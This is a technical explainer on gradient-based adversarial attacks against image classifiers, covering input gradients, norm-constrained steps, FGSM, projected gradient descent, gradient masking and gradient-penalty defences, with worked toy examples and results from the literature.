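# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the L-BFGS-B method

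## Background: classifiers, losses and small changes to an input

A gradient-based adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier might label photographs or detect malicious programs. The attack computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's error changes with each part of the input, and uses it to choose what to alter. Researchers run such attacks to measure how small a change can make a model fail.

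The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004. Work on deep neural networks began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change to an input that would cause a misclassification. The name stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after four mathematicians, with a final B for bounds. Images are still the usual test case, partly because pixel values vary continuously, so gradient methods apply to them directly.

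### From an image to a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input vector x (for a grey-scale image, the list of pixel intensities) and returns one score per class. These scores are called logits and written z_1, z_2 and so on. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels takes 784 numbers and returns ten logits, one per digit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the prediction is correct.

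Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Many other formulas would also do this. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives softmax by adding a preference for high entropy, which keeps the probabilities as spread out as possible given the scores. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the most probable class is the one with the largest logit.

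Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Cross-entropy is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the right answer, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. Cho's reason for not using the error itself, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, is that a tiny change nearly always leaves it the same, so its derivative doesn't show which way to go. The derivative of cross-entropy does, but cross-entropy is only a proxy for the error. A higher loss usually brings a wrong label nearer but doesn't guarantee one.

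A toy classifier with two pixels and three classes makes this concrete. Let

z_1 = 5x_1 + x_2 − 1
z_2 = x_1 + x_2
z_3 = x_1 + x_2 − 1

and take the image x = (0.5, 0.5), whose correct class is 1. The logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the loss 0.41 and the margin 1.

### The input gradient

In training, the optimiser differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the images stay fixed. An attacker uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed, differentiates with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The vector of these pixel derivatives is the input gradient, g.

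Computing g takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get the loss. The backward pass (backpropagation) applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back to the pixels, which gives every entry of g at once. Estimating g by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the loss would take an extra forward pass per pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper on visualising what a network responds to, applies the same computation to a class score instead of the loss and reports that a single backward pass was enough for a whole image.

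For cross-entropy the input gradient has a simple form:

g = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y

where ∇z_k is the vector of derivatives of logit k with respect to the pixels. Cho derives this identity for the weights, and the algebra is the same for the input. In the toy classifier it gives g = (−1.34, 0). The first entry means that darkening the first pixel raises the loss, at an initial rate of 1.34 per unit of intensity. The second entry is zero because the second pixel moves all three logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities alone.

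These are rates at one point. They describe a very small change exactly and a larger one only approximately.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x and that the model misclassifies. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation.

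Papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from an input x that the model classifies correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack that uses the easiest wrong label needs no change on the other 20% of inputs. Counting those zeros lowers the average distance. In this report, "adversarial example" means a misclassified neighbour of a correctly classified input, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues.

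A norm turns the perturbation into a single size. Three matter most:

- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

The perturbation δ = (−0.3, 0.4) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.7, an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. Adding it to the toy image gives (0.2, 0.9), with logits 0.9, 1.1 and 0.1, so the label switches from class 1 to class 2.

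The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a change stay close together when an image has two pixels, but can differ widely when it has many. A change of 0.01 to each of 784 pixels has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of 0.28 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.84. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 28 times as large. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm. It also depends on the pixel scale. Most papers put intensities between 0 and 1, so one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255. A common ℓ∞ limit on this scale is 8/255, or about 0.03.

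The box constraint requires every coordinate of x + δ to stay between a lower and an upper bound, which are 0 and 1 on this scale. A pixel at 0.9 can therefore increase by at most 0.1, however steep the gradient. Without this constraint, an attack could return an input that is not a valid image.

Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that these norms reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person, though they grant that no norm does so perfectly. Actual attackers may ignore norms. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small-norm attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones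 too, although resisting small-norm attacks does not show that it resists realistic ones. That seems to me a sound reason to measure resistance to small-norm attacks.

### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one wrong label chosen in advance. In the toy classifier, the logit of class 3 is always one below that of class 2, so no perturbation produces label 3, although label 2 is easy to reach. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest targeted perturbation over all wrong labels. Published distances for targeted attacks depend heavily on how the researchers picked the target, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

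*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack raises the loss as much as it can with a perturbation no larger than a chosen size ε, so it gives a success or failure for each image at that ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it gives a distance for each image, and the success rate at any ε can be calculated from these distances.

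The choice of ε can change how models rank in a comparison. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied ε for attack-resistant models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the models moved at least five places in the ranking.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With full, or white-box, access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can run the backward pass. With only query access, the attacker submits inputs and gets back labels or scores. They can estimate gradients from many queries, or build an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that the target model misclassifies it too. Full access is a strong assumption about a real adversary, but a sensible one for an evaluator, who owns the model and wants to test the worst case.

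### What an attack can prove

If an attack finds a perturbation of size d that changes the label a classifier assigns to an image, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has size at most d. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true minimum for that image, however crude the search was. One forward pass on the perturbed image confirms that the label has changed.

The bound can be loose. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4) shows that the toy image's ℓ2 minimum is at most 0.5. But the label changes as soon as x_1 drops below 0.25, whatever the value of x_2, so lowering x_1 by just over 0.25 is enough.

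A failed attack does not show that there are no adversarial examples nearby. An attack that altered only the second pixel in the toy example would fail at every setting, even though the label changes just 0.25 away. Multiplying all three logits by 100 causes a subtler failure. Every label and the distance to the boundary stay the same, but the probability of class 1 at x is now so close to one that the input gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes, and an attack that follows this gradient can fail. This is a simple case of gradient masking, where a model's input gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples lie close by.

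Researchers have made this mistake with real defences. Defensive distillation, a retraining method, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded against it on every image they tried, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, never less, so an evaluator with several attacks should keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to test an attack by modifying the model so that it certainly has adversarial examples and seeing whether the attack finds them. If the attack does not find them, its failure on the original model is weak evidence of robustness. Showing that no perturbation below some size works requires a mathematical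 proof, which is much harder to obtain for large networks.

Random testing is no substitute for a directed search. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### One gradient or many

Linearising the loss near x means approximating it by L(x) + g·δ, where δ is the perturbation and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x. Computing g once is enough to find the direction that increases this approximation most for a step of any given size. The largest increase per unit of step size is called the dual norm of g. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this idea to build a one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

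The linearised loss is less accurate away from x. For the toy perturbation (−0.25, 0), it is 0.74, while the true loss is 0.86. The logits in this example are linear functions of the pixels, so the error comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy.

L-BFGS-B computes the gradient at each new point and estimates the curvature, or how the slope changes, from the differences between successive gradients. It uses that estimate to choose the next step while keeping every pixel within its bounds. The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues applied it to a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and repeated the search for different weights. This takes so many forward and backward passes per image that Goodfellow and colleagues considered it impractical for generating training data. Their one-step method needs far less computation, but Carlini and Wagner caution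 that it is designed for speed and is not meant to produce minimal perturbations.

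## Linearising the loss to find the most sensitive direction

The input gradient g gives the rate at which the loss changes along each pixel axis. Most perturbations change many pixels at once, so an attacker also needs the rate along every direction in between. The chain rule supplies it. Suppose the image moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, and write the loss on the way as L(x + tδ), with t running from 0 to 1. The derivative at t = 0 is

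g·δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + ... + g_nδ_n

where n is the number of coordinates. If the loss kept rising at this initial rate, it would have risen by g·δ on reaching x + δ. That gives the first-order Taylor approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

For a smooth loss, the error of the linear approximation shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation's size. Halving δ halves the predicted rise in loss and cuts the error to about a quarter.

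The approximation has no maximum, because doubling δ doubles the predicted rise. The attacker therefore picks a norm and a limit ε, and maximises g·δ over all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Since g has already been computed, this maximisation doesn't involve the network, and it has a closed-form solution for each of the three common norms.

### The best step under each norm

An ℓ∞ limit lets each pixel change by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately. Pixel i adds g_iδ_i to the linearised loss. This term is largest when δ_i has the sign of g_i and the full size ε. The best step is therefore δ = ε·sign(g), which raises the linearised loss by ε|g_i| for each pixel and ε‖g‖1 in total.

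Under an ℓ2 limit, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖2‖δ‖2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the best step points along the gradient. This step is δ = ε·g/‖g‖2, and it increases the linearised loss by ε‖g‖2.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes to the pixels can sum to at most ε. Each unit of change to pixel i can raise the linearised loss by |g_i|, so the best step puts all of ε on the pixel with the largest |g_i| and raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖∞. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, list these three steps and add that the one-pixel step works badly in an attack with few iterations.

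The greatest rise is always ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of norm 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general version: to first order, an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, apply the same result to each step of a multi-step attack. Written out for one coordinate, the best step is

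δ_i = ε·sign(g_i)·(|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

With q = 1 the exponent is zero, so the step depends only on the sign of each partial derivative. With q = 2 the step is proportional to the gradient. As q grows, the step concentrates on the coordinate whose derivative is largest in magnitude.

### A four-pixel example

Take g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0) and ε = 0.1.

| Norm that limits δ | Best step | Dual norm of g | Predicted rise |
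|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016, 0) | 3.20 | 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.30 |

The most sensitive direction at an image therefore depends on how the attacker measures the size of the perturbation. Under ℓ∞, the third pixel moves as far as the first, although its derivative is six times smaller. If the attacker instead measures size in ℓ2 and allows a length of 0.1, a sign step scaled to that length increases the linearised loss by only 0.26, while a step along the gradient increases it by 0.32.

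A limit of 0.1 allows much more change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1, so the last column does not show that ℓ∞ attacks are the strongest. The sign step in the table, for example, has an ℓ1 norm of 0.3. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest comparing attacks at limits of ε_p = ε_∞·n^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. For four pixels, the limits are 0.1 for ℓ∞, 0.2 for ℓ2 and 0.4 for ℓ1. The predicted rises become 0.45, 0.64 and 1.2, so the order reverses.

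### Pixels at or near their bounds

These formulas do not account for the box constraint. Suppose the first pixel in the example already has the value 1. Its derivative is positive, so brightening it would raise the loss, but it is already at its maximum. If the other pixels can change freely, the largest possible increases in the linearised loss fall to 0.15 under ℓ∞, 0.11 under ℓ2 and 0.10 under ℓ1, where the whole budget goes to the second pixel.

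Computing the unconstrained step and then clipping any pixel that leaves the range gives the right answer under ℓ∞, because each pixel's change is limited separately. Under ℓ2, the clipped step has a predicted rise in loss of only 0.04, about a third of what is possible. Under ℓ1, clipping removes the entire perturbation.

Croce and Hein derive the correct ℓ1 step. The attacker ranks the pixels by |g_i| and pushes the top one to its bound, then the next, until the budget runs out. If the first pixel is at 0.96, it uses 0.04 of the budget and the second uses the remaining 0.06, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.18. The box therefore spreads the best ℓ1 step over more pixels. On CIFAR-10 a common ℓ1 limit is 12, and no coordinate can change by more than 1, so a step that uses the full budget must alter at least 12 of the 3,072 colour values. For an image with uniformly random pixel values,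 Croce and Hein calculate that the step alters more than 2ε values on average, which here is 24. Using an attack that respects the box exactly, they showed that earlier work had overestimated how well several models resist ℓ1 perturbations.

Concentrating the change on a few pixels may matter less than the formula implies. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the total ℓ1 budget but capped the change to any single coordinate. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and model that they tried without adversarial training, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. Under the linear approximation, a cap forces the attacker to use pixels with smaller derivatives, which weakens the attack only slightly if many derivatives are nearly as large as the largest. This is probably true of these models,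 though the attacks recompute the gradient many times and so don't test the one-step formula directly. Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap worked far worse than enforcing the cap during the search, by up to 88 percentage points.

### How little a random direction achieves

Comparison with a random step of the same ℓ2 length shows how much the attacker gains from knowing g. The predicted change in loss for the random step is ε‖g‖2 cos θ, where θ is now the angle between g and that step. On average, cos θ is zero, since a random step is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

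An attacker who can reverse the step when it points the wrong way still gains little. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, so for a random unit vector the squared component along any fixed direction averages 1/n. The average absolute component is about

√(2/(πn))

For n = 784, the random step gets 2.85% of the best rise, so the gradient step raises the loss about 35 times as much. The random step would get 42% of the best rise in four dimensions, and about 0.2% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The gradient step does better because the contributions of all the pixels add up, while those of a random step mostly cancel.

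Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that training on images with random noise is an inefficient way to resist adversarial perturbations, because most of the noise has almost no effect on the loss. Networks they trained this way still misclassified more than 86% of their gradient-based adversarial examples.

### How the rise grows with the number of pixels

An 8-bit image can't record differences smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should treat two images as the same if no pixel differs by more than that. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why even a linear classifier can fail to do so. Let the score be w·x, where w has n entries of average size m. The perturbation ε·sign(w) changes each pixel by only ε, but it raises the score by

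ε‖w‖1 = εmn

With m = 0.1 and no value changed by more than ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.78 for a 784-pixel image and by about 151 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 colour values.

This calculation holds m constant, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that m is not constant in real networks. Engineers initialise a neuron's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that its output stays on the same scale however many inputs it has. The average weight m then shrinks like 1/√n, so εmn grows like √n. In the example, the larger image has 192 times as many values, so the increase in the score is about 14 times as large, or roughly 11 instead of 151.

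The result extends to deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is the sum, over all active paths from that pixel to the logit, of the product of the weights along each path. Wider layers have more paths but smaller weights. These two effects cancel everywhere except at the input, which leaves a mean squared derivative of 1/n for an image with n pixels. So ‖g‖2 does not depend on the image size, while ‖g‖1 grows like √n. With the limits ε_p = ε_∞·n^(1/p), the predicted rise in the loss grows like √n under every ℓp norm. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, and it applies only before training.

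To find out what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on test images still increased linearly with √n. Vulnerability increased with it, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. If the norm were exactly proportional to √n, it would be eight times as large at 256 pixels as at 32.

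Copied pixels add no information, and a network could in principle average them and be no more vulnerable, so the extra vulnerability must come from the classifier and not from harder images. Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) weakened the dependence of vulnerability on image size, and strong adversarial training removed it. The same experiment on shrunken photographs, which have real detail at the larger sizes, showed essentially the same dependence.

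Gradient norms on the enlarged training images, by contrast, fell during training and stopped depending on image size, even without a defence. They rose on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation away from the training points.

### Is linearity the main cause of adversarial examples?

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets spread densely through the input space, and that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks makes such pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as ReLU, and keep the older sigmoid units in their nearly linear range, because nearly linear units are easier to train.

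"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives three pieces of evidence that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave linearly. A single step computed from the linearised loss fools many different networks. Softmax regression, whose logits are linear functions of the pixels, also has adversarial examples, so nonlinearity can't be necessary for them. Networks of radial basis functions, which are strongly nonlinear because each unit responds mainly to inputs near one point, are less vulnerable.

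This supports the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions can be enough to produce adversarial examples. It lends weaker support to the further claim that linearity is the primary cause, since a step along the gradient would also work on a curved loss that keeps rising in that direction.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. They first dispute the dimension argument. As n grows, the score w·x grows in proportion to the change εmn. To test this, they trained two linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, one on the standard 28 by 28 images and the other on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits was 4.6 for the small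 images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, these are changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, although the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

This result is compatible with the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured, because that growth depends on how the weights relate to the image. If the signs of the weights follow the pattern that distinguishes the classes, the terms of w·x add up as n grows, and the score grows as fast as the perturbation's effect. If the signs are unrelated to the image, as at initialisation, the terms of w·x largely cancel while those of w·δ still add up, so the perturbation's effect grows faster than the score by a factor of √n. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers had learned weights that looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. The large test-image gradients in the deep networks suggest that those networks had kept more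 of their initial randomness. The dimension argument therefore applies only to the part of the weights that training leaves unconstrained.

As a further objection, they describe a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following the gradient from an image in the black class turns its right half grey at the boundary and then white, at which point the image really belongs to the other class. The example is artificial, and Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples. Still, the example shows that linearity and high dimension don't determine whether a classifier has them.

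Tanay and Griffin point out that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on digits are plainly visible, while those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, are invisible and look like noise. An explanation of why the linear classifiers fail may therefore not explain why GoogLeNet does.

Their own explanation is that the boundary between the classes tilts. Suppose one class sits at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). The boundary x_1 = 0 separates them at a distance of 1 from each. The boundary x_1 + 10x_2 = 0 gives both points the same labels, so it is equally accurate on the data. But it passes within 0.1 of each point because it depends mostly on x_2, a direction in which the data never vary.

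Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, but tilting the boundary can still change very few labels. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels, but by their formulas it brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary. They found that weak regularisation, meaning a weak penalty on complex solutions during training, lets a support vector machine's boundary tilt this way as the model overfits. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) places this account closer to that of Szegedy and colleagues than to the linear one, although a tilted boundary can be flat and needs no pockets.

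The mathematics and experiments behind the boundary tilting explanation concern linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is still an analogy. The explanation does fit the finding that gradients stay large away from the training points, where the data put few constraints on the weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gave a different explanation for large gradients, which is that the network has learned patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did much better than chance on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried useful information about the classes. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year by constructing adversarial examples that carry no such information,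 which suggests that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns and others are errors.

None of these objections undermines the linearisation, since g·δ gives the initial rate of change whatever made g large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and found that vulnerability followed the average gradient norm along almost the same curve for each. They used perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common 8/255 limit, so this is good evidence that large gradients explain failures at very small perturbation sizes. Linearity alone does not explain why the gradients are large, and the case for calling it the primary cause looks weak.

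### Penalising the input gradient

If ε times the dual norm of g predicts the damage, a defender can train the network to keep that norm small. Input-gradient regularisation adds the norm to the training loss:

L(x) + λ‖g‖_*

Here ‖g‖_* is the dual norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun proposed the ℓ2 version in 1991 under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

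The penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Suppose the defender averages the loss on each image with the loss after the best one-step attack. To first order, the attacked image has loss L(x) + ε‖g‖_*, so the average is L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this equivalence, so training on sign steps amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on g when ε is small. In their experiments, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The choice between penalising the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ2 norm also made little difference, because the two norms rose and fell together across their networks.

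Logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, needs no approximation, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score in favour of the correct class by exactly ε‖w‖1. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that this term sits inside the loss, so unlike an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights, it fades once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin. When they applied an ℓ1 penalty to the first layer of a deep network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%, although adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

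Training with the gradient penalty normally requires differentiating the gradient itself, which takes another backward pass. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) avoid some of this computation by measuring how much the loss rises over a tiny step in the attack direction and dividing by the step's length. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 penalty on the average gradient norm, sometimes adding a penalty on the largest norm in each batch.

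| Training method | Error on clean images | Mean ℓ2 norm of g | Median ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example | Error at ℓ∞ size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.07% | 1.90 | 0.09 | 100% |
| One-step adversarial training | 3.87% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 92.7% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.58% | 0.59 | 0.30 | 98.3% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1, plus penalty of 1 on the largest norm | 5.98% | 1.02 | 0.52 | 93.7% |

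The light penalty more than tripled the median distance and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. These distances are only upper bounds, and a defence that masked the gradients could produce similar numbers. Finlay and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack too, but a gradient-based attack was generally the most effective under ℓ2, which makes masking less likely.

The defence almost completely fails at 8/255. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, which is several times any median distance in the table.

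The table also shows that the average gradient norm does not reliably rank models by robustness. The most heavily penalised network has a larger mean norm than the lightly penalised one, yet adversarial examples lie farther from its images. Rescaling the logits also changes the norm without moving the boundary, as the toy classifier showed. A network could therefore lower its norm just by shrinking its logits, though training limits this because very small logits leave the cross-entropy high.

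The gradient at an image also doesn't show how steep the loss becomes nearby. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or 0.69, since the correct class can have at most half the probability. If the loss started near zero and rose at the undefended network's mean rate of 1.90, it would reach 0.69 at a distance of 0.36, four times the measured median of 0.09. In one set of their own networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients at the original images were on average half as large as those at nearby points. They suggest this may be why training on multi-step attacks, which recompute the gradient as they move, protects better than a one-step method.

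Results for larger perturbations agree with that explanation. Finlay and colleagues cite an error of 54.2% at 8/255, compared with 12.8% on clean images, for a network that Madry and colleagues trained on multi-step attacks. Two years later, Pang and colleagues' multi-step baseline had an error of 13% on clean images and 49% under the strongest attack they tried at about the same size.

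## Turning the direction into an adversarial example

The linearised loss gives a direction and a predicted increase in the loss, but an attack has to return an image that the model misclassifies. The simplest attack computes one gradient and takes one step. Other attacks recompute the gradient at each step, or linearise the margin instead of the loss.

### Gradient descent against a malware detector

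Gradient attacks have also been used in computer security. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradient descent to disguise malicious PDF files. Their detectors gave malicious files high scores, so the attack changed a file to lower its score while keeping it within a distance d_max of the original. Each iteration took a step of fixed length against the gradient of the score, and if the step went past d_max, the attack moved the file back to the limit. Biggio and colleagues listed L-BFGS among the methods that could solve this problem, but chose plain gradient descent.

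The detectors counted keywords in PDF files. Deleting an object from a PDF can corrupt it, so the attack could only add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, it kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until that keyword's count reached the upper bound, then moved to the next one. This is the box-constrained ℓ1 step, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files and attacking the copy.

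Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to flat regions in the score. The network's score s came from a sigmoid, so its gradient contains the factor s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at s = 0.999. For most malicious files, the search stalled within a few iterations. Adding a term that rewarded resemblance to known legitimate files allowed the search to progress, so the apparent robustness was largely a failure of the attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes targeted and untargeted extensions of this attack from two classes to many.

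### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes the best ℓ∞ step for the linearised loss and stops there:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the desired wrong label t in place of the correct one, and steps so as to lower it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t))

In both cases the attacker then clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The whole attack requires one forward and one backward pass, plus a forward pass to check the label.

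In the toy classifier with three classes, g = (−1.34, 0) at the image (0.5, 0.5). The untargeted step therefore darkens the first pixel by ε and leaves the second unchanged. With ε = 0.2, the margin falls from 1 to 0.2 and the label stays the same. With ε = 0.3, the image becomes (0.2, 0.5), which the model labels 2. A step targeted at class 3 is identical, so it also changes the label to 2 instead of the intended 3.

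Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results on networks without a defence:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The values of ε are large by later standards, since 0.25 is about eight times the common limit of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that 0.25 is reasonable for MNIST because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 value is on a different scale because preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

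For logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε. Let the correct label be y = 1 or y = −1, and let s = y(w·x + b) be the score in its favour. The loss, log(1 + exp(−s)), rises as s falls. Its gradient with respect to x is −yw times a positive number. That number depends on x, but the signs of the gradient's entries do not, so recomputing them would not improve the attack. One sign step lowers s by ε‖w‖1, the largest drop possible. On a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

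This argument fails with three or more classes, even if every logit is linear. The cross-entropy gradient then mixes the directions towards several wrong classes, in proportions that change with their probabilities.

In deep networks, the direction can stop being a good one within a short distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, attacked Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved its accuracy at ε = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Raising ε to 32 made little further difference, and accuracy fell almost to zero only as ε approached 128, where the perturbation also makes the image unrecognisable to people. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) similarly reports error rates under FGSM of 63% to 69% for every ε from 2 to 32, although a perturbation sixteen times larger should allow a much more effective attack.

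### Projected gradient descent

One remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and clipped the image after each step so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than ε. Their rule for choosing the number of steps gave ten for ε = 8. They also ran a targeted version aimed at the class that the model considered least likely, since an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that this version caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases.

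Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. In its ℓ∞ form, one iteration is

x^(k+1) = Π(x^(k) + α·sign(g^(k)))

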